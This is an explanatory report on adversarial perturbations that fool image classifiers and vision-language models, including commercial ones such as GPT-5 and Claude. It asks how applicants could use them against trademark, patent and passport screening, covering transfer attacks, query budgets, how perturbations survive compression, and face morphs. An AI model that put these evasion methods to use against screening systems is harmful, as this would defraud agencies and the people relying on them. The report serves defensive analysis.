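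A larger limit does not necessarily help a one-step attack either. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the error rate under FGSM on ImageNet stayed between about 63% and 69% while ε rose from 2 to 32. An agency that tests a classifier only with FGSM should treat a good result with caution.

### Recent vision and vision-language models

Ordinary image classifiers are still easy to fool in white-box tests. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 100 steps of targeted PGD. Its accuracy was 94.1% without an attack, 66.5% with ε at 1/255, 3.7% at 3/255 and 0.7% at 5/255. Most of the drop occurred between ε = 1/255 and ε = 3/255.

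The same weakness affects tasks closer to government work, such as identifying people from photographs of their faces. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a network for this task fell from 95.8% accuracy to zero under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods. Changes to the image were limited to about 8/255.

CLIP, a widely used family of models that match images with text, did even worse for the size of the change. In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026), undefended CLIP models averaged 3% to 6% accuracy on six image collections when the change was limited to 1/255.

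Developers can reduce these errors by training classifiers to resist attacks, but many errors remain. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes an ImageNet classifier trained this way that correctly classified 79.1% of ordinary images but 53.1% of the same images under AutoAttack at 4/255.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, vary much more in how easily they are fooled. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes attempts to alter an image so that these models treat it as a different, randomly chosen image. When larger changes were allowed, the attack succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a small model. On Phi-3.5-Vision, it succeeded about 2% of the time at every limit on the size of the change. Phi-3.5-Vision may be unusually resistant, or this attack may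 be poorly suited to it.

Another test, in *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), changed both a picture and its caption, then asked models whether the two matched. The strongest attack succeeded on 70.6% of pairs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 94.1% with LLaVA-Mistral-7B, although the attackers had prepared the changes on a different model. An older attack succeeded 68.6% of the time against GPT-4.1 Mini and 47.4% against GPT-5 Mini, so the newer model was more resistant. Because the captions changed too, these figures overstate what an attacker could do by changing only the image.

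Attacks have also worked on larger commercial models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) shows examples against GPT-5, Claude 4.0-extended and Gemini 2.5-Pro, all since superseded. When changes were limited to 16 steps out of 255, participants judged only about 32% of the altered images to be altered. In one case OpenAI's o3 model zoomed in on the altered area and flagged it as uncertain, but its final answer still came close to describing the attacker's chosen image. If an agency screens applications with a model like this, such a warning will help only if someone reads the model's reasoning.

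### Why small changes work

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues thought they were rare pockets, scattered among normal images, that random sampling would almost never find. But Goodfellow and colleagues found that if they kept moving an image in the right direction, the wrong label persisted over a wide range. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) also treats such dense regions as evidence against isolated pockets.

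#### Near-linear behaviour and many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks behave too much like the weighted sum in the puma example. Developers favour components whose output changes in nearly a straight line with their input, because these are easier to train, but this also lets many tiny changes add up. The success of FGSM supports this argument, since the method assumes straight-line behaviour. The researchers also tested a strongly non-linear network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points. It got 55.4% of attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

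*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation. Many networks are made of linear pieces, so the space of possible images divides into regions, and the network is exactly linear within each. If the linear explanation held exactly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. This rules out exact linearity, but the path could cross many regions while the network still responds in roughly the same direction overall.

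The advantage of a computed change over random noise also grows with the number of pixels. In the puma example, the computed change was 100 times as effective, which is the square root of the 10,000 pixels, and with a million pixels of equal weight it would be 1,000 times as effective. Some theorists argue that in a space with so many dimensions, almost every image lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong, even if the classifier makes few errors overall.

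In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) doubt that theories based on the number of dimensions explain enough. They altered a set of training images to keep mainly the features used by a hardened network. A new network trained normally on these images became more resistant, even though the images had as many pixels as before, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new network classified 42.2% of images correctly at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network, but only 2.0% at 8/255. The objection is therefore convincing for very small changes and weaker for larger ones.

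#### Predictive features that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues propose that images contain patterns that help predict the label, even though people do not notice them and tiny changes to the image can reverse them. They call these patterns non-robust features. In ordinary training, a network learns any pattern that improves accuracy, so it learns these along with features people do notice, such as ears and tails.

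"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" assigned a wrong label to each CIFAR-10 training image and perturbed the image until a standard network gave that label. A person looking at the new training set would see, for example, dogs labelled as cats. A fresh network trained on this set was then tested on normal, correctly labelled images. It got 63.3% right when the wrong labels were random and 43.7% when every image in a category received the same wrong label, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The new network could hardly have learned to recognise real cats from pictures of dogs unless the perturbations contained patterns that real cats also have.

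Researchers still disagree about what these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in the way ordinary features are. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

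Crawford and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of adversarial example. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether a perturbation made for the original also affected the copies. If it did, it had probably used a pattern in the data. Otherwise, it had exploited a quirk of one particular model, which they call an adversarial bug. About half the successful attacks had almost no effect on the copies at a perturbation size of 1/255, compared with only 0.1% at 8/255.

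The two kinds respond differently when someone edits the image. When the same researchers applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to altered images, about 86% of those that exploited bugs returned to the correct label, while 95% of the ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's label. An agency that routinely crops or straightens images would stop some of the weakest attacks but few of the stronger ones.

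#### Overlapping features

A newer explanation is that attacks exploit overlap between the features a network stores. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. An attacker can activate many unrelated features a little, so that the overlaps add up to a large change in the one the attacker is targeting.

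Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that in small artificial models, more superposition generally made a model more vulnerable, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only with an indirect measure. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this reduction to the feature explanation, saying that training against attacks makes a network abandon non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less.

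In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps between features in small models to predict the best perturbation. PGD found nearly the same perturbation, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Random directions had a similarity of 0.00. When they gave a model enough dimensions to keep its features apart, all 1,000 attacks failed.

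The pattern was weaker in their image classifiers. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of an attack was 0.89 when they forced a CIFAR-10 network to represent ten categories in two dimensions, but only 0.16 when the network had ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only possible cause.

These explanations are largely compatible. Near-linear behaviour and the number of pixels explain how tiny changes can add up, while predictive features explain why changes in certain directions alter the answer. The feature experiment is probably the strongest evidence, because it used real images and produced a result that nobody would expect from the other theories. It also suggests that an agency cannot solve the problem just by making its classifier more accurate on ordinary applications, since non-robust features improve that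 accuracy.

### Larger changes that ε does not measure

The limit ε is a convenient but sometimes poor measure of what people notice. If an applicant shifts a black-and-white line drawing by one pixel, many pixels along the lines switch from black to white. Those pixels change by 255/255, the maximum possible, yet the drawing looks the same. The measure also becomes meaningless if ε is too large. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

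A patch is a small area that the attacker may change as much as necessary. In the puma example, suppose the pixels are mid-grey, so that each can move by 0.5 in either direction. A patch of 11 by 11 pixels covers 1.2% of the image, but it can move the score by 121 × 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.61, which is enough to change the classifier's answer from cat to mountain. People would see the patch but might take it for a stain, a stamp or part of the design.

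Sen and colleagues note that an attacker can design a patch that works on many images without knowing which one it will go on. They also report that Papernot and colleagues succeeded 97% of the time by changing an average of about 4% of each input's features. In other work they describe, stickers on real stop signs misled classifiers. An applicant could similarly put a pattern on an object before photographing it, and the image file would show no sign of editing.

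An applicant can rotate or crop an image without computing a gradient. With some way to see the classifier's output, the applicant could try several angles or crops and submit one that it misclassifies. Developers often include random crops and small rotations in training, as Crawford and colleagues did, which helps a network classify images with similar changes but may not help with larger ones. Applicants also have ordinary reasons to tilt or crop a picture, so an official who notices the change has little reason to suspect manipulation. For a trademark applicant, the main disadvantage is that the office would register the tilted logo instead of the one the business uses.

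## Attacks by applicants who cannot see the model

Agencies do not usually publish the parameters that white-box attacks require, and an applicant can't file thousands of versions of a drawing to see which one works. Instead, the applicant can compute the change on a freely available substitute model and hope it also works on the agency's model, or submit queries to the agency's system and learn from its outputs. Some recent attacks use both methods.

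### Substitute models

Transfer is the tendency of an adversarial example built on one model to fool another. It happens because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar patterns. Crawford and colleagues found, using copies of one network, that larger changes transfer better. This is probably why many transfer attacks let each pixel change by up to 16/255, or about 6% of the range from black to white.

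The usual substitutes are public encoders such as CLIP. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and images with similar content get similar embeddings. To make a puma pass for a mountain, the attacker picks a picture of a mountain, t, and looks for the change δ that brings the two embeddings closest together on several encoders at once:

maximise Σₘ cos(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(t)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

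Here fₘ is the m-th encoder and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A change that works on every substitute is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five substitute models and 1,000 pairs of images. In August 2026 they tested the altered images on five commercial vision-language models, which they had not queried while computing the changes. On average, 66.7% of the images made the model describe the attacker's chosen subject. The rate ranged from 55.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and was 75.6% for Claude Opus 5.

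Success depends heavily on the attack method. With the same substitutes and limit, an earlier attack succeeded 0.1% of the time on six slightly older commercial models, while the new one succeeded 75.0% of the time. An agency therefore learns very little from seeing one transfer attack fail on its classifier. Much of the improvement came from varying the image's brightness and colour balance while computing the change. Without this step, success in a smaller test fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

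These rates also depend on what counts as success. Jia and colleagues asked another model, GPT-4o, to compare descriptions of the altered image and the target image, and counted a similarity score of at least 0.5 as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results for a threshold of 0.9, at which its best attack succeeded only 3.3% to 15.0% of the time, depending on the commercial model. The lower threshold is probably closer to the trademark case, since a classifier that detects a mountain will assign a mountain code even if it gets the details wrong. Neither threshold counts images that only stopped the model from recognising the original subject, though that could be enough to hide a logo.

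However, these researchers mostly altered photographs. Many logos have large areas of flat colour, where a change of 16/255 would probably be easier to see.

Another experiment tested classifiers that accept or reject pictures, which is closer to what an agency does. Commercial image editors check each uploaded picture with a moderation classifier and refuse to edit it if it seems to break their rules. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) altered harmless photographs so that these classifiers would reject them, to protect people's pictures from misuse. They succeeded more than 88% of the time on services from OpenAI, Google and xAI. However, companies have good reason to refuse when in doubt, so it may be easier to trigger a refusal than to make a classifier choose one particular code out of thousands.

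### Learning from the system's answers

If a system returns a score, an attacker can change one pixel slightly and see whether the score goes up or down. Repeating this for every pixel in the 10,000-pixel puma picture takes 10,001 queries, one for the original and one for each changed pixel. An attacker with the model's parameters can get the same information from a single backward pass.

Other methods need fewer queries because they change many pixels at once, but Nasery and colleagues note that these methods typically still need thousands to tens of thousands. They estimate that this would cost over $50 per image on a commercial image editor. At 15 to 30 seconds per query, even 1,000 queries would take about four to eight hours. The attack is even harder if the system returns only a label, because most small changes don't affect the label, so the attacker learns nothing from them.

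Attackers need far fewer queries if they use them only to guide an attack on substitute models. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, covered parts of an image, queried a model about it, and recorded which parts affected the answers most. They then used eight public encoders to compute an adversarial change concentrated on those parts. One version of the attack sent the target model 121 queries per image. The other queried an open model instead and did not use the target until the final test.

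| Target model | Success with no queries to the target | Success with 121 queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 70% |

The queries helped by only four to six percentage points, and with 100 image pairs per model, differences this small could be due to chance. The similarity threshold was only 0.3, so the rates are not comparable with those of Jia and colleagues. But if the pattern holds, limiting queries would do little to protect an agency against this kind of attack, because attackers can get most of the same guidance from an open model.

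Even a few queries can help an applicant check finished images. Suppose an applicant uses substitute models to prepare five altered versions of a logo, each with a 30% chance of fooling the target. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one version works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and the applicant needs at most five queries to find it. The real figure would be lower, because versions built on the same substitutes tend to fail together.

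### Logos, image searches and copyright filters

Phishing detectors face a problem much like a trademark office's. A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or shop to steal passwords, so its logo has to look right to people but go unrecognised by software. Some detectors identify the brand from the logo and check whether the web address belongs to that company.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) found that both simple and adversarial changes could seriously weaken logo-based detectors, and that the adversarial changes transferred from one detector to another. Detectors that compared screenshots were more stable. One of the simple changes was removing the logo, which would not help an applicant who wants to register it.

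Real phishing attackers tend to rely on crude changes. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) counts their tactics on 100 pages that a commercial detector handled poorly. The logo was blurry on 23 of them, stretched on 11 and replaced by a different one on 12. The researchers could not confirm that these changes caused the errors because they had no access to the detector, and only the attackers know what they intended.

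An image search can miss a similar picture without assigning any wrong label. It typically computes an embedding for the uploaded picture and lists the stored pictures with the most similar embeddings. Suppose an earlier puma logo has a similarity of 0.90 to a new one, and the examining attorney looks at the first 100 results, the last of which scores 0.75. If the applicant can alter the new logo enough to bring the similarity below 0.75, the earlier logo won't be among the results the attorney sees. The applicant can find the earlier logo in the public register and lacks only the office's encoder.

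Transfer attacks on vision-language models work by shifting embeddings, so in principle they should also disrupt an image search. But a search is harder to fool when examiners can adjust their queries. Design Vision, the image search for US design patent examiners, accepts up to seven images per query and lets the examiner decide which visual features count most, according to the USPTO's *Design Vision* (2025).

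*Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2019) describes the best-known attack on a deployed matching system. The researchers wanted to hide songs from AudioTag, a music recognition service, and from Content ID, which YouTube uses to find copyrighted material. They could not see either system, but the makers of the music app Shazam had published how their software identifies a song by the peaks in its sound frequencies. The researchers rebuilt a simple version of that software as a small neural network and used it to compute changes to the songs that moved the peaks.

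AudioTag and Content ID both recognised the original clips of two pop songs but missed the altered ones. On a signal scale of 0 to 1, the largest change was 0.03 for AudioTag, which listeners would not easily notice. Content ID required a change of 0.10, which was quite noticeable, although people could still recognise the songs immediately.

Random noise also worked, but it had to be about four times as large for AudioTag and three times as large for Content ID. In the puma example, where the attacker knew every weight, the advantage over random noise was about 100 times. The two cases differ in many ways, but part of the gap is probably due to the audio attackers not knowing the model. The experiment covered only two songs and doesn't show whether the attack would work on Content ID today, but it shows that a rough substitute, built from a published description of another company's product,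 was once enough to fool a major commercial system.

Saadatpanah and colleagues also explain that copyright filters are vulnerable because most uploads infringe nothing. A filter therefore has to be cautious about declaring a match, and a modest drop in similarity can be enough to escape it. An image search that always lists the closest trademarks has no cut-off for a match, so an examining attorney who scrolls further may still find the earlier logo.

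### What public tools reveal before filing

Trademark applicants in the United States can try two official AI tools before they file. The USPTO opened its public image search on 2 April 2026 (USPTO, *Trademarks introduces AI features to make your experience easier*, 2026). The other tool, which generates mark descriptions and colour claims, was available by 27 April (USPTO, *New Trademark Center features*, 2026).

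Both tools help honest applicants, who can find a conflict early or avoid a badly worded description. They also let applicants test altered images. If an altered logo no longer brings up the earlier mark, or the suggested description mentions a mountain when the logo shows a puma, the applicant knows that the change has fooled at least one model the office uses. How useful this is to an attacker depends on whether the office's staff use the same models.

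Clarivate (2026), which sells information and software for intellectual property work, announced in July that it provides the technology for the office's public image search. It also sells related image search technology to law firms and companies, so some applicants may be able to practise on a similar system without using the office's. The announcement does not cover the tools that examining attorneys use. The law firm Akerman notes that the office has not published detailed technical specifications of the matching algorithm.

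The image search is also separate from the design search codes. In *Trademark search system updates*, the USPTO warns that the two methods may give different results and recommends using both. Hiding a logo from the image search therefore does not necessarily change the logo's codes.

The description generator has a closer link to the office's internal work. The USPTO listed it in March as "Class ACT #4" and later described it in an article as part of the same tool. A shared image model is therefore plausible, but one product name can cover several models. The office could also use one model with different instructions for each task. An error in the description would then often, but not always, come with an error in the codes.

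Nasery and colleagues have some evidence that practising on an organisation's public model can be a poor guide to fooling its internal one. OpenAI offers a public moderation model that is separate from the one inside its image editor. When the researchers used a query attack to fool the public model, the altered images triggered some refusals from OpenAI's editor but did not reliably fool it, and they did not transfer to the other companies' editors. Using the public model only to choose the best version of an image did not help either, and sometimes made the results worse.

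Feedback can also go out of date, because an applicant who tests a logo in April and files in June may face a different model. The success rate of attacks against xAI's editor changed considerably between early and mid-June 2026, and the researchers suspect that unannounced updates were the cause.

Other feedback arrives only after filing. Class ACT's codes appear in the trademark record, so applicants can see how the tool coded their own logos and other people's. When an examiner uses Design Vision, the public file shows which of the application's images served as queries, which filters the examiner applied and what the search returned, but it omits the uploaded images. The public can use these records to check an examiner's work, and an applicant can use them to learn whether a drawing brought up the closest earlier design. But the applicant gets only one result per search, and it comes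 too late for the drawing already on file.

### What filing does to a perturbation

An office may resize an image, compress it or reduce its range of colours before passing it to a classifier. Each step can damage a perturbation, especially a small, fine-grained one.

When software halves the width and height of an image, it may replace each block of four pixels with their average. If the applicant has changed the four by +2, −2, +2 and −2 steps, the changes cancel out and the perturbation disappears, whereas changing all four by +2 raises the average by 2 and the perturbation survives. JPEG compression has a similar effect because it represents each small block of the image as a mixture of patterns and rounds off their strengths, usually more coarsely for fine patterns than for broad ones.

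Attackers can prepare for image processing by randomly shrinking, blurring and compressing the image while they compute the change, which leaves only patterns that survive. Nasery and colleagues did this and tested the results on 48 photographs of people. Halving the image size, compressing it to a JPEG quality of 50 and simulating a screenshot did not reduce the attack's success rate. Converting the pictures to greyscale lowered it to about 79% on Google's editor. Simulating a photo of a screen, with added noise, blur and rotation, left it above 80%. That test is the closest to printing and scanning a drawing, but a real scanner could affect the image differently.

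Jia and colleagues measured how often their attack and an older one, MPCAttack, still worked after similar processing. The figures are averages over six commercial models, with 100 image pairs per model.

| Processing | Newer attack | Older attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 69.0% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 80.3% | 64.0% |
| 16 levels per colour instead of 256 | 77.8% | 60.5% |
| Median filter | 60.5% | 38.2% |

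The median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in the three-by-three block centered on it, disrupted the attacks most. Offices could add such steps to clean inputs, but ordinary compression will not clean them well enough.

Simple arithmetic explains the third row of the table. With 16 levels, neighbouring levels are 17 of the original steps apart. If pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 2 steps moves a pixel to a different level about 2/17 of the time, or 12%. A change of 16 steps does so about 94% of the time. The attack used changes of up to 16 steps, so it is not surprising that most of its effect survived.

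#### Pure black and white

A pure black-and-white file stores each pixel as either 0 (black) or 1 (white). If an applicant darkens a light grey pixel from 200/255 to 198/255, both values are about 0.78, and software that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 will turn either into 1. The pixel is therefore white with or without the attack, and the file keeps no trace of the change.

A change of 2/255 survives rounding only if it moves the pixel across the midpoint. For example, 128/255 rounds to 1, but 126/255 rounds to 0. Of the 256 possible values, only 126, 127, 128 and 129 are close enough to the midpoint for a change of 2/255 to flip them. A clean line drawing has few such pixels, mostly along the soft edges of its lines. The pixels that flip change completely between black and white, so the result is no longer the perturbation the applicant computed.

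An applicant who expects the conversion can still move a line slightly or add black specks, and those changes will survive it. The conversion therefore protects against faint noise but not against altered drawings in general.

US rules normally require black-and-white drawings for patents, which can also make it harder to divert an application with noise. If the office stores a drawing using only pure black and pure white, faint noise has almost no chance of reaching a classifier. Greyscale and colour drawings, where the office accepts them, lack this protection.

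Colour trademark images are more exposed, because the file can record a change of 2/255 in any of a pixel's three values. Compression may remove changes that small, but the measurements above show that larger ones often survive it.

Trademark applicants can file a drawing in colour or in black and white. According to trademark guidance reproduced on USPTO.report, an unofficial website, an applicant who claims colour as part of a mark must submit a matching colour drawing. A black-and-white drawing covers use of the mark in any colour. An applicant who files in colour to preserve a perturbation would therefore get narrower protection for the logo.

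## Manipulated photographs in trademark, passport and subsidy applications

Agencies have received many manipulated photographs. In the known cases, people edited pictures, staged them, blended two faces or animated a stolen portrait. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an applicant using a computed perturbation to fool an agency's application classifier. The best-measured cases are in trademark applications, where people mostly reviewed the photographs.

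### Fake proof that a trademark is in use

A US trademark applicant normally has to prove that the mark is in use in commerce. The proof, called a specimen, is typically a photograph of the product with the mark on it, such as a shirt with a brand label. The specimen is separate from the drawing of the logo, which the trademark office's software codes for searches. An examining attorney decides whether the specimen shows real use.

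A trademark applicant who has never sold a shirt can take a picture of someone else's and paste a new brand name on the label. Beebe and Fromer (2020) cite evidence in *Fake Trademark Specimens* that some regional governments in China paid citizens about $800 for each US registration, when an application cost less than $300. An applicant with a fake photograph could keep more than $500 and avoid the much higher costs of actually selling clothes in the United States.

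To find out how common such fakes were, Beebe and Fromer drew a random sample of 365 from the 6,752 applications filed from China in 2017 that covered only clothing and claimed the mark was already in use. A sample this size gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. They examined every specimen for signs of fraud and ran the images through Google's reverse image search to find other copies online.

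| Sign of possible fraud | Applications | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Unpronounceable nonsense word as the mark | 162 | 44.4% |
| Breaks in the image that suggest digital editing | 95 | 26.0% |
| Same image used for another company or mark | 46 | 12.6% |
| Another company's mark visible on the product | 19 | 5.2% |
| Irregular tags | 11 | 3.0% |
| Foreign price or delivery address | 5 | 1.4% |
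| Mark misspelled on the product | 2 | 0.6% |

Beebe and Fromer also counted brand cards that were not attached to the product. They judged 244 applications, or 66.9%, fraudulent because each had at least one of these signs. Some of the fakes were careless. One applicant put a ROOZOOE tag on a garment with CHANEL printed repeatedly along its sleeves, and another, applying for CYCLING STARS, sent a picture of a product that read "Cyling Stars".

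The 66.9% is an estimate based on suspicious signs, since nobody could check whether each applicant really sold the goods. One of these signs is a nonsense name, which many genuine online sellers also use, as Beebe and Fromer acknowledge. Without it, their estimate falls to 39.7%. The lower figure is safer for judging photographs, because a strange name is not evidence that anyone altered an image.

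Beebe and Fromer also estimated that fraudulent applications from China made up 14.0% of all use-based US trademark applications in 2017, or 8.3% without the nonsense words. This assumes that the clothing applications were typical of all Chinese applications that year, which they may not have been. Beebe and Fromer chose applications covering a single class of goods partly because these are cheaper and so more likely to attract fraud.

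The office refused only 49 of the 365 applications on the ground that their specimens were digitally altered or otherwise manipulated. It therefore missed at least 46 of the 95 applications with visible signs of editing. Of the 244 applications that Beebe and Fromer judged fraudulent, 59.8% reached publication, when other companies can object, and 38.9% ended in registration.

Examining attorneys sometimes noticed the editing but not where the picture came from. For example, they refused a photograph of a scarf with the brand BEAL as digitally altered, but did not find the same picture, which was online with Burberry branding. The trademark office objected to the specimens for SWTDDY seven times and then registered the mark, although one of the specimens closely matched a photograph already on file for a different brand.

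The number of applications refused for digital alteration rose from 1 for those filed in 2012 to 180 for 2015, 3,473 for 2016 and 9,252 for 2017. Closer checking could explain part of the increase. The 9,252 refusals were still only about 2% of the applications filed in 2017.

### What the trademark office does about fake specimens

The office issued new guidance on fake specimens in 2019, but many still got through. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Improve Controls over Examination of Trademark Filings* (2021) reports that auditors found at least one sign of a fake specimen in 167 (37%) of 448 approved applications from October 2019 to April 2020, and more than one sign in 78. The auditors picked the applications for traits such as country of origin, so the percentage does not apply to all the applications the office approved.

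The most common sign, in 82 applications, was that someone else sold the same goods under another brand or no brand. In 31, the mark seemed to float over the product instead of following its surface. In 30, somebody had crudely stuck labels on containers or plain boxes. An examining attorney can see a floating mark by looking closely, but has to search elsewhere to learn that another company sells the same product. One manager told the auditors that examining attorneys may not know some goods well enough to notice when a mark is in an odd place.

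The sample also included 140 applications that examining attorneys had first refused because the specimen looked fake, then approved after the applicant sent something else. In 41 of them, the new evidence also looked fake. An applicant learns from a refusal what looked wrong, much as an attacker learns from a query in a black-box attack, except that the applicant is learning how to fool a person.

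The share of applications refused for fake specimens also varied by examining attorney, from zero to 20%. Differences in the applications they received could explain part of the range, but the auditors also found cases where one attorney refused a specimen and another approved a similar one from the same applicant.

#### Specimen farms

Some filing firms fake an entire shop instead of a single photograph. They build a website with hundreds of products, paste a different trademark on each picture, and submit the product pages as specimens. The USPTO's *Third parties can challenge applications or registrations with invalid specimens* calls these sites "specimen farms" and warns that they may have supported tens of thousands of registrations. Some of these registrations then go up for auction to people who need one to join an online platform's seller programme.

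A page from a specimen farm can look genuine by itself. The office recommends checking the rest of the site for signs such as a phone number like 123456789, a homepage that doesn't load or goods that nobody can buy. These signs aren't in the photograph, so a classifier that looked only at the image would miss them.

#### From checking pictures to checking filers

The USPTO still relies on people to judge each specimen. *TMEP 904.04(a)(iii)* (2024), part of its manual for examining attorneys, requires them to check every specimen carefully for signs of digital creation or alteration. After registration, the office also audits renewal filings whose specimens look digitally altered or come from specimen farms, according to the law firm Finnegan.

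Software helps the USPTO look for doctored images, though it is unclear how much. In GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Drives New Efficiencies at USPTO*, Jamie Holcombe, then the office's chief information officer, said that image search was "at the forefront of some of our fraud efforts", including the search for fake images, but he gave no detection rate. The USPTO's overview of measures to protect the register also mentions "innovative solutions" for finding doctored specimens but does not describe them.

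Image search is a sensible tool here because so many applicants reuse pictures. An applicant could try to defeat it by altering the photograph, perhaps just by cropping or mirroring it. There is no evidence that applicants do this to fool the office's software, and in 2017 many used pictures that a free Google search could find.

The USPTO's newer tools look for suspicious filers. The office says it has tested an AI "watchdog" that analyses data about trademark submissions, and that the tool flagged the same top offenders staff had already identified. This result does not show that the tool can find new offenders. In its March 2026 presentation, the office listed a tool for detecting unusual filing behaviour as still in development and reported having shut down 1,013 user accounts.

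Filers are worth examining. The auditors found that five attorneys had submitted 20% of the applications that examining attorneys suspected of having fake specimens, but only 6% of all applications. Improving or perturbing the photographs would not hide this pattern. A filer could spread the work over many accounts, but this is harder now that the office verifies account holders' identities.

According to the USPTO's *Fighting fraud* (2026), the office removed more than 52,000 invalid applications and registrations in the last fiscal year, and in the following six months it issued orders aimed at about 10,500 more. The recent orders deal with improper signatures, unauthorised practice of law and false information, among other violations. Some of these filings probably contained fake specimens too, but the totals are not a count of fake photographs.

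#### What image generators change

The USPTO (2024) warned applicants in April 2024 not to submit AI-generated specimens, because these do not show a mark in actual use. An image generator probably saves a trademark forger little money, since pasting a word on a photograph was already cheap. It mainly makes the forgery harder to detect. A good generator can make a label follow the folds of the cloth, with no floating logo or visible break, and can create a new picture with no original for a reverse image search to find.

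Beebe and Fromer found these signs in 95 and 46 applications. A repeat of their study on current filings would therefore probably miss more fakes, even if applicants cheated no more often than in 2017. The office would have to rely more on evidence outside the picture, such as whether anyone can buy the product.

All these specimens, including the AI-generated ones, are ordinary fakes made to look real to an examining attorney. An adversarial perturbation would be useful only if a classifier decided whether a specimen looked genuine.

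### Passport photographs that match two people

In countries where passport applicants can supply their own photograph, someone can use software to blend two people's faces into a single image, called a morph, and submit that. The passport office compares it with the applicant, sees a good likeness and issues a genuine passport. The second person can then travel on it, because the photograph looks like them too. The usual checks for forged documents find nothing wrong, since the government made the passport.

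To make a morph, software marks the same points on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It shifts the points on each face toward their average position and then blends the colours of the two pictures. Ghostly double edges often appear around hair and collars, but the forger can retouch them. According to Help Net Security's *New NIST guide explains how to detect morphed images*, people can make morphs with phone apps, desktop graphics programs or AI tools, some of which leave flaws such as uneven skin tone or unnatural details around the eyes and lips.

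#### Why the software accepts both people

Face recognition uses embeddings, as image searches do. At an automated border gate, the system compares the embedding of the passport photograph with that of a live picture and accepts the traveller if the two are similar enough. The threshold can't be too strict, because people age, change their hair and stand in different light.

Suppose the system accepts a pair with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60. The embeddings of two people, Anna and Berta, point in directions 80 degrees apart, so their similarity is cos 80°, or about 0.17, and neither could use the other's passport. An ideal morph would lie halfway between them, 40 degrees from each:

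cos 40° ≈ 0.77

Both women would then pass. These numbers are invented, and a real morph would not be exactly in the middle, but it could be well off the middle and still match both women. The forger can also choose two people who already look alike, which brings the morph closer to both.

Raising the threshold to 0.80 would stop this morph but also reject more honest travellers whose photographs are old or poorly lit, so a stricter comparison alone cannot solve the problem.

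A morph differs from the perturbations used against image classifiers in that the change to the picture is large and the forger needs neither a gradient nor knowledge of the recognition system. It works because the photograph resembles two people. Morphs therefore tend to fool different recognition systems, and officials as well, whereas a perturbation may fail on a model it was not made for.

#### Known cases

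In the best-known case, a political stunt in 2018, the German art collective Peng! announced that one of its members had obtained a genuine German passport using a photograph that blended her face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. The case showed that a passport office could accept such a photograph, but not how often criminals succeed with one.

Police in Slovenia have also reported finding morphs in real passport cases. The number of reported cases is a poor estimate of the total, because neither of the people whose faces are combined in a successful morph has any reason to tell the authorities.

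#### How well detectors work

The US standards institute NIST tests software that tries to detect morphs. Some detectors look for traces of blending in a single photograph. Others compare the photograph with a second one that the agency trusts, such as one taken at the border, and check whether the differences are typical of two pictures of the same person.

One of the leading two-photograph detectors catches roughly 72% of morphs when the agency accepts one false alarm per hundred genuine photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Detectors that use one photograph still have trouble with new kinds of morphs, and a forger can choose a new tool after the agency has bought its detector.

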